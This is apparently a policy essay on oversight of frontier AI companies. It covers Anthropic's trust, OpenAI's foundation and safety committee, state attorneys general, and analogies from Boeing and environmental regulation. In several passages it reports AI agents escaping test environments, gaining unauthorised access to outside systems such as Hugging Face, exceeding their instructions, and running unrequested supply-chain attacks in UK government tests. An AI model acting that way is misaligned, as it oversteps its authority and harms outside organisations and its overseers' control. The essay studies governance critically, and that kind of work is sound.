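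The trust lacked a majority in October because it had left a seat empty for about five months, not because anyone had taken the majority away. The seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops.

The stock market listing may have weakened its position further. The table compares the charter that loops described with the arrangement that Head Topics reported after Anthropic filed its prospectus.

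| Who fills the seat | Before the listing | Reported arrangement after it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 3 |

The trust would also need the committee's consent to remove the seventh director. If the committee, which the founders are expected to control, refuses every candidate, the seat stays empty and the board can split three to three. It is unclear whether the chief executive would still break the tie, as the old charter allowed. If so, the founders could gain from leaving the seat empty. Head Topics compiled its account from another outlet's story, so it is weaker evidence than the prospectus. But Anthropic itself says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for such a limit.

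The founders control most other shareholder votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes, including in elections for the directors the trust does not choose (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them can't agree, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the company for 90 days.

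The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, according to KSL, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups. This makes it harder for outside shareholders to take over the board quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trust's power could therefore grow with time, if the trust survives until then.

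### Can the trust stop a decision?

Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important company decisions. That power would make the trust much stronger than a body that only chooses directors.

Anthropic's prospectus does not appear to give the trustees a direct veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company explicitly denies that they have authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

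The newspaper may have meant an indirect power. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops assumes that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. If the trustees objected to a transfer, they could ask their directors to vote against it, or replace those directors, but they could not give them orders, because directors must use their own judgement.

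This might work for a transfer that takes months to negotiate, but it is much less useful against a release due in two weeks, unless the trust's directors already share its concerns. The trust agreement or a separate voting agreement could still contain a direct veto, but Anthropic had published neither when loops examined the charter in October.

### Who can overrule the trust

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's original terms let the trustees and stockholders change the trust by agreement. Until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, the trustees and directors could do so too. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful.

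Anthropic called the last of these a kind of "failsafe". Having one makes sense because the trustees choose their own successors, and nobody else could otherwise take away their power if they became corrupt or reckless. But a body that oversees a company on the public's behalf is less secure if the people who profit from that company can abolish it. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but describes this power to end the trust as a key difference between them.

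Loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders overrule the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders will receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters, presumably including overruling the trust.

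If he is right, outside investors can no longer end the trust by themselves, which answers an old criticism. But insiders may be a greater threat to it in a dispute over safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 97% of the staff threatened to leave. If Anthropic's trust had Dario Amodei dismissed and the staff reacted similarly, they might not need to threaten to leave, because they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

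### The trustees and their record

Trustees elect one another to one-year terms. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

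A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if the trustee never gains from its share price. The trust's independence from shareholders doesn't remove this incentive. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was too gentle with the company as a trustee.

The trustees also have less experience of AI safety than the original five, who included Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But experience in other fields can be useful. Bernanke has supervised banks that knew much more about their own risks than he did, and Stubbs has led large scientific projects. They would still need someone to tell them when a company's safety test was inadequate.

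Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to align the board with the company's mission. Because the trustees own no shares, they can choose directors who are willing to lose money for safety, and the mission can outlast the founders. On this view, the trustees are a backstop in case the board loses sight of its purpose, and they do not need to approve each model.

Critics doubt that the trust would work as a backstop. Before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of the company's ethics, also describes the trust as weak and opaque. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the outlet behind the Head Topics story that the trust could hold Anthropic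 accountable only to a limited extent.

The public record can't settle this argument, because the trust has had no known fight with management. It has elected directors, including Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Its trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, according to Kahn, and Anthropic has sent them reports on the capabilities and safeguards of new models. The trustees may have changed some of those models. But the trust has not publicly removed a director or opposed a release, and it made no known use of its powers when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

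### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper. It chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. These powers are among the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general.

However, most of the people who hold these powers also sit on the board they are supposed to check. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom are also directors of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A majority of the foundation's board is six, so at least four of the votes to remove a company director would have to come from members of the company's board, possibly including that director.

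Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing, and they can raise a problem in one meeting without waiting for a report to another board. When they deal with safety as directors of OpenAI Group, they are supposed to consider only the mission. But they would have to ignore how their decisions affect a company whose success they are also responsible for, and no outsider can check whether they do.

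Some also have investments that could be affected. The report card's critics, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit, write that Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. They call this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings show a conflict of interest, but more evidence would be needed to show that they influenced the contract or any safety decision.

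The safety committee is more independent than the full board. Kolter is not a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board's meetings and receive information about safety. The committee's main weakness may be limited capacity. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could realistically do the work. The agreement requires the foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources, but outsiders do not know how many people work for it or which tests they can run without asking the company.

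### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Axios had reported that he joined the company's board as well, but OpenAI announced his appointment only to the foundation's board, and the report card lists him as a director of the foundation only. Whether he also joined the company's board matters because the agreement required the foundation to have, by 27 October 2026, a second director who did not sit on both boards.

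The critics accept that the foundation did the minimum, but they doubt its intent. They are right that adding one independent director to such a large board changes few votes. They also suspect that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity, because it came during the outcry over the attack on Hugging Face. Publicity and the approaching deadline could both have been reasons, but we can't infer from either how Christiano will use the seat.

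His expertise may matter more than his vote. As a member of the safety committee, he can ask about test results that a banker or lawyer might not know how to question. According to the Longterm Wiki, he led alignment research at OpenAI and was a founding trustee of Anthropic's trust. His experience with both companies makes him hard to mislead, but it also shows how few people they draw on to oversee them.

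### Who held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the months after the attack on Hugging Face. If overseers had persuaded them to, this would be good evidence that quiet influence works and that an unused power can still have an effect. The table shows who publicly took responsibility. It mentions reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

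| Action | Who is on record | Stated or apparent reason | Known role of an oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced 18 August | The company | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | None |
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, announced 31 August | The company | Its own models' unauthorised access to outside systems | None |
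| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September | The company | Agents had exceeded their instructions; it wanted additional safeguards | None |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | None |

The last decision, to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best documented. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but not controlled enough. It sounds as if managers and researchers decided that the product was not ready, which they could do without pressure from a board.

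The decision also required less sacrifice from OpenAI than many that an overseer might want. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that ignores its instructions. We would have better evidence of an overseer's influence if the managers had wanted to ship a model and changed their minds after the safety committee objected.

Public pressure and fear of regulators may have contributed to the delay and the pauses. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and by then California was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had agreed. The August pauses are harder to attribute to California's investigation, which became public only in September, although the companies could have expected one. No published document shows that any of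 these pressures caused a particular pause. The companies cited incidents and inadequate safeguards.

The overseers may still have had an unrecorded effect. Managers might hold back a model because they expect the safety committee to reject it, even if the committee never meets to discuss it. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks before the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. But the pauses are weak evidence of this effect, because management had good reasons to act anyway. Suppose a company with influential overseers would pause after such an incident 80% of the time, and one without them 60% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the overseers had influence should raise it to only 57% on learning that the company paused.

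Minutes or a trustee's account of the company's plans before and after it spoke to the trust could provide better evidence. Until someone publishes such evidence, the pauses show that the companies can restrain themselves after a visible failure, but not that the trust or the foundation can restrain a company that wants to continue.

### Two constitutional powers

Countries have longer records of unused powers than AI companies do. In Britain the monarch must approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. The power to refuse still exists in law, but it has little value as a threat because Parliament and the public came to see approval as automatic. A monarch who refused today without ministers' support would probably put the monarchy at risk.

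In November 1975, Sir John Kerr became the first governor-general of Australia, the monarch's representative, to dismiss a prime minister. The upper house had been blocking the budget of Gough Whitlam's government. Kerr gave Whitlam no warning, partly because he feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him first. He immediately appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as prime minister, and the upper house passed the budget the same afternoon. Whitlam lost the election a month later by a landslide.

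When Governor-General John Kerr dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam in 1975, he used a power that had gone unused since Australia became a federation in 1901. The dismissal stood. Kerr had a successor ready to take over, the support of the Senate majority that had been blocking the government's funding, and an election that let voters decide the outcome. OpenAI's board had no comparable support when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. The Australian case suggests that a power can survive long disuse if enough other powerful people support its use. It also shows why an overseer might hesitate to act, since Kerr faced so much hostility afterwards that he left office early.

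### How power wears away

A company's leaders rarely need to abolish an oversight body to weaken it, because they can influence who joins it, as the founders reportedly can at Anthropic through the nominating committee. The overseers can also weaken it themselves by leaving a seat empty or choosing people who are unlikely to object. Each appointment may be reasonable, and no single one would justify a dispute. After several years, though, the body may have no members willing to use its formal powers.

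Overseers also come to depend on insiders' accounts. A trustee who has read 20 pre-release reports without finding anything alarming may begin to treat them as reassurance instead of checking them. If she has never asked for the underlying test logs, she may not know whether the company has to provide them, and asking for the first time during a crisis will look like an accusation.

Anthropic's financial commitments make intervention harder each year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's amended prospectus listed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A trustee who wants a long delay must now consider whether the company could still pay its suppliers. A short delay would be easier to afford, since Mowshowitz counts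 $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand.

The listing also lets more people see each day how much money an intervention would cost them. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's finance chief, Rao (2026), reported on 27 November 2026 that he had sold 830,000 shares at about $90 to $92 each, for roughly $75 million, so the shares were evidently trading by then. Each founder has about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, but the rest would still be worth more than $4 billion at that price. Employees who could lose a large part of their savings may resist a delay even if they share the trustees' concerns.

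But the listing may have made the threat of leaving more effective, even if the trust's formal power has become harder to use. Investors would now react at once if one of the trust's directors left Anthropic's board and explained why. Public companies also have to disclose more about their risks and directors.

Finally, the people whom an overseer constrains can rewrite its powers when the company's needs change. Preparing for a stock market listing gives them an occasion, because lawyers must revise the charter anyway and investors want certainty. If Head Topics is right about the seventh seat, such a revision ended the unconditional right of Anthropic's trust to choose a majority of the board. Delaware law normally lets the holders of a class of shares vote on charter changes that harm that class, so the trust probably had to agree. It might have received something in return, such as a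 share with no expiry date, but any such terms are not public.

OpenAI may face similar pressure. An expert quoted by Fortune in June 2026 said that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. The foundation could not object very forcefully if its directors also wanted the listing to succeed. Whether the agreement changed would depend largely on the attorneys general.

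### What helps a power last

A long fixed term protects an overseer who annoys the people around her. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so colleagues who find one difficult can soon replace her. Governors of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, serve terms of up to 14 years, and under the law as Congress wrote it, the president can't remove one just for disagreeing about policy. A trustee with a single term of five or six years would have less reason to please anyone. The trust could also bar trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave, so that they would not be negotiating with a future employer.

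Longer terms also protect a trustee who does nothing, so they would work better with a rule about empty seats. For example, if the trust or the nominating committee had not filled a vacancy within 60 days, the chief executive could lose his right to break ties until they did. Neither management nor the trustees could then weaken the board's independence by delaying appointments.

Someone outside the company can also enforce an overseer's duties. The OpenAI Foundation recently appointed Christiano 48 days before a deadline it had agreed with the attorneys general. Anthropic's trust had no known deadline for replacing Kreps and left the seat empty for at least five months. These are only two cases, many other things could explain the difference, and the foundation did no more than the agreement required. Still, a duty with a deadline that someone else can enforce is harder to neglect than a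 power the overseer may use at any time.

Using power regularly in small matters may help most, because it makes intervention normal. OpenAI's safety committee could vote on every major release and sometimes send one back for another week of testing. Managers would learn that such an order was not an attack on them, and the committee would find out, before it faced a higher-stakes decision, whether it could get the evidence it needed.

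A committee that votes on every release can still approve them all out of habit. To guard against this, it could publish how many releases it has changed or delayed, and ask an outside evaluator to review a few of its approvals each year. Anthropic's trust can't vote on releases, but before deciding whether to keep each of its directors, it could ask them which management decision they had most seriously opposed and what happened next.

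## Whether regulators lose cooperation when they act

A company can stop sharing information with a state attorney general, although it can't remove him or deny him another term as it could a director. A regulator who fears losing that information may hold back for the same reason as a director who wants to keep the chief executive's trust. OpenAI's dealings with California and Delaware are the best test so far at a frontier AI company, because the same two attorneys general negotiated with it in 2025 and investigated it a year later.

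### The bargain of October 2025

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company changed the plan after both attorneys general became involved, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The new version left the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI still needed the two officials not to oppose it. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

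At this stage OpenAI wanted something that only the attorneys general could give it, and they used this to press the company while keeping its cooperation. In September 2025, after news reports had linked chatbots to suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board that its plan was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman, as reported in Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

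Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out similar terms in a separate statement. These are the main conditions on safety and nonprofit control in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- **Choosing directors.** The foundation keeps its rights to appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.
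- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **Stopping a release.** The Safety and Security Committee keeps its power to halt releases and has an effective right of approval over the company's other safety and security actions.
- **Separate members.** The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
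- **Consent.** The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors.
- **Notice.** The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review major transactions and send the foundation the bill.
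- **Regular contact.** Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least annually.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object. His promise depended on OpenAI having given him complete information, and he reserved all his rights. A San Francisco court resolves any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI can't cancel these meetings without breaking the agreement, whereas a company that falls out with a regulator can usually cancel voluntary briefings.

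### From bargaining to a lawsuit

The states' approach hardened during 2026, first over chatbots and then over the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 42 attorneys general | Served a subpoena about OpenAI's business practices and effects on users |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general | Wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena about the attack |
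| Early September | California | Opened a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California | Served a subpoena, which Bonta announced the next day |
| 2 November (reported) | Delaware | Served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California | Sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group |

California's subpoena went beyond Hugging Face. When announcing it, the state's Attorney General described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Delaware is not publicly known to have gone beyond the subpoena Baker reported.

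California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during testing while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Bonta says the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

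Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget. He also wants the company to return money, give up profits and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, but courts can count violations differently. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for about 275,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, which an appeal court cut to $302 million. Even so, an order that changes how OpenAI develops models is probably a bigger threat to the company than the penalties.

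OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal with the problem. He pointed to its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, which is the latest public news of the suit (Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). No court is known to have ruled on any of them.

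A ruling could take years. Santa Clara County sued paint makers in 2000, arguing that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance, and the case did not settle until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if the state shows that it has a good case and that waiting would do serious harm.

### Did OpenAI share less because the states acted?

Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, while OpenAI says it has cooperated. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a lot about one attack and refuse to answer questions about others.

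The suit's count of publicly known incidents complicates Bonta's accusation. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report, the complaint says OpenAI has made 27 incidents public. If so, Bonta's office learned of more than 50 that the public did not know about. The total is of limited use without details, because a loss of control might be an attack on a hospital or a harmless visit to a forbidden website.

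It is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have shared more without a subpoena. By the time California served one, the company faced demands from dozens of states, and its lawyers had reason to worry that anything it wrote to one attorney general might help another. The dispute over withheld information began before Bonta sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused it. The subpoena might have caused it, or OpenAI might have been just as guarded in reply to a friendly letter.

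OpenAI's public tone has hardly changed. It promised to "engage constructively" when 42 states served their subpoena in June (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*), and Pusateri used almost the same words after California sued. Such promises are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what investigators receive. But OpenAI evidently saw no benefit in openly refusing to deal with investigators.

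The lawsuit may eventually produce more information than friendly meetings would have. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Musk's suit against OpenAI brought out, among other things, Sutskever's account of Altman's 2023 dismissal, which OpenAI had never published. The company can fight such demands, but a judge decides whether it has to comply.

A clumsy demand can also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing. In one of the 16 requests in its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to name everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators would learn from the names whom to interview. But an engineer who expects her name to reach a prosecutor may raise her next concern in person instead of in writing, leaving both the board and the state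 without a record of it. Investigators could reduce this risk by asking for the concerns first and for names only where they need a witness.

Losing a dispute does less damage to a regulator's influence than to a director's. In the worked model, acting at once is the better choice if an overseer has more than about an 83% chance of keeping her influence after a failed attempt, and few directors could expect odds that high. If a judge dismisses California's suit, Bonta will still supervise charities, serve subpoenas and hold OpenAI to the 2025 agreement. But a ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover AI testing would weaken every later threat to use that law.

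### What the 2025 bargain bought

The attorneys general can fairly claim that they saved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which the company had planned to end. They also turned promises into duties that a court can enforce. Even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters urging the attorneys general to block the restructuring, called the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions a "silver lining", according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. A suit to block the plan might have taken years, and if the states had lost, OpenAI could have restructured without any conditions.

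Some evidence also suggests that the safety committee has real power. Zico Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused delays many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reports that he recalled no pushback. This is the best public evidence that an overseer inside a frontier AI company can delay a release, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company's leaders resisted. The attorneys general also can't take all the credit, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024 and the dates of the two delays are not public.

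Critics think the states got too little. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Much of the agreement preserved existing arrangements. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

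The agreement also has a gap in incident reporting, which matters more after July 2026. The 21-day notice covers changes to OpenAI's ownership, mission, charter and location. OpenAI must keep the attorney general informed about its operations, but the agreement sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident, such as losing control of its agents for weeks, and no penalty for failing to report one.

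Bonta could have sued without his agreement with OpenAI, because the two laws named at the head of his complaint apply to businesses in general. The agreement did not take away his power to sue, but it was also not the main basis for his suit.

Once Bonta gave his consent, he could no longer use the threat of withholding it. In October 2025, OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion in funding if the attorneys general held out, and they could refuse without a judge's permission. A year later, Bonta has to prove his case. He could not have saved that leverage for later, because OpenAI needed an answer by the end of the year, but he could have demanded more in return for his consent. For example, a duty to report any escape from a test environment within three days would have put almost no burden on OpenAI at the time and would have been very useful the following summer.

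California may have bargained less hard because it wanted OpenAI to stay. The agreement begins with the company's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. By 2026 California was attracting $366 billion in AI venture capital, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A regulator with that much at stake has reason to go easy on the companies that bring in the money, but Bonta still sued OpenAI.

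OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. If it asks the attorneys general to modify the agreement, they may get another chance to bargain.

### Boeing and its regulator

Supporters of quiet influence expect a cooperative regulator to learn more than a hostile one. Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known counterexample. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

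The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. An FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who checked the company's designs for the agency. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the 737 MAX certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated the great majority to Boeing, including the plan for flight controls.

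Delegation made some sense, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA, which could not have hired enough people to replace them. But those engineers worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure in the delegated work. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful late in development. In 2020, the US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the change but key certification engineers did not.

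A House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's lack of openness and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. But an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was broadly effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. Both conclusions could be right if delegation works for routine parts but fails when a company has a commercial reason to play down something new. Boeing had such a reason, because airlines would have had to pay for simulator training if the FAA had decided that pilots needed it.

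The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

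After that the FAA became much stricter. It kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months and took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new plane as fit to fly. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and kept the cap there until October 2025. Boeing continued to cooperate, submitting plans, admitting inspectors and waiting, because it couldn't sell aircraft without the FAA's approval.

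The federal prosecutors who dealt with Boeing had a less encouraging experience, one closer to California's. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department put off prosecuting the company in exchange for more than $2.5 billion and a promise to improve its compliance. The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a year later agreed to drop the case in return for new promises. An agreement of this kind does little to restrain a company unless officials are willing to enforce it.

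Boeing's directors had relied on the regulator too. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders sue them under the duty of oversight that *Marchand* had applied to an ice cream company's directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn assumed these allegations were true for the purpose of the ruling. She reasoned that compliance with FAA rules did not show that the directors had monitored safety themselves. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

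The FAA trusted Boeing's engineers and Boeing's board trusted the FAA, so neither properly checked MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Something similar could happen at OpenAI if the safety committee and the attorneys general each assume the other is watching.

### Publishing bad news about a company that lets you in

The UK AI Security Institute is in a weaker position than the FAA, because it can't force a company to provide a model for testing or to withdraw one. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not yet given it the early access they had promised at a summit the previous November. The institute published its first results that May without naming the five models it had tested, all of which would answer harmful requests after simple tricks. By the end of the year it was publishing results for named models that it had tested before release.

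Its findings have since become more awkward for the companies. On 28 September 2026, the institute reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's limits. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

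No company is publicly known to have cut the institute's access in response. If anything, access has grown, since a company that turns off its filters for a tester lets the tester see more than customers do. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish bad news and keep its access.

But this is weak evidence. OpenAI had already said Astra's cyber capabilities were at the Critical level, so the report confirmed a danger the company had announced. The report also appeared 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to stop the launch. A finding that embarrassed a company just before a release would be a harder test of its cooperation. Outsiders also can't see what the institute chose not to publish, or which tests it didn't request because it expected a refusal. A legal right to test models before release would remove much of this doubt.

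### What studies of inspections and fines have found

Environmental regulators have inspected and fined thousands of factories, so researchers can measure what happens afterwards. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations. The study examined which of those sites then improved.

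Sites were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the rules before. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

The finding about threats is worrying for anyone negotiating with a company that needs a favour, as the attorneys general were in 2025. A company that makes a promise to escape trouble may lose interest in keeping it once the trouble has passed. Close surveillance could make up for this, which is a reason to think that the quarterly meetings and paid experts in California's agreement matter as much as its more ambitious clauses. But the sites that received explicit threats may also have been the ones that regulators already distrusted. Although Short and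 Toffel allowed for each site's record, a record doesn't include everything an inspector knows.

*The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews research on inspections and penalties, most of it on large American plants such as paper mills and steelworks. Inspectors visit the plants they suspect, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected plants can misleadingly link enforcement with more pollution. Better studies compare a plant's behaviour before and after an inspection, or estimate how likely the plant was to be inspected.

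These studies generally find that inspections and penalties reduce later violations, at the plants concerned and at others nearby. In one of the strongest results, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine on a paper mill cut violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined themselves but now took the regulator more seriously. Warning letters and other penalties without a fine had no detectable effect.

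Magat and Viscusi (1990) studied paper mills that had to report their own discharges. An inspection cut pollution by about 20% and made mills more likely to file their reports, so regulators who acted got more information from the companies. Because the law required those reports, the result is a better guide to the European Commission's formal requests than to the private conversations the UK institute depends on.

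AI companies differ from paper mills in ways that could weaken these effects. A mill's manager knows what the regulator measures and can usually fix it, whereas OpenAI may not know how to stop its agents from breaking out. There are also only a few frontier companies, and each can afford to fight a fine for years. Still, the research gives little reason to fear that companies will stop cooperating with a regulator that penalises them, as long as the law requires them to keep reporting. It supports frequent inspections and modest fines over years of inaction followed by one enormous lawsuit. The states have not tried frequent inspections and modest fines with AI companies.

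## Whether overseers know enough in time

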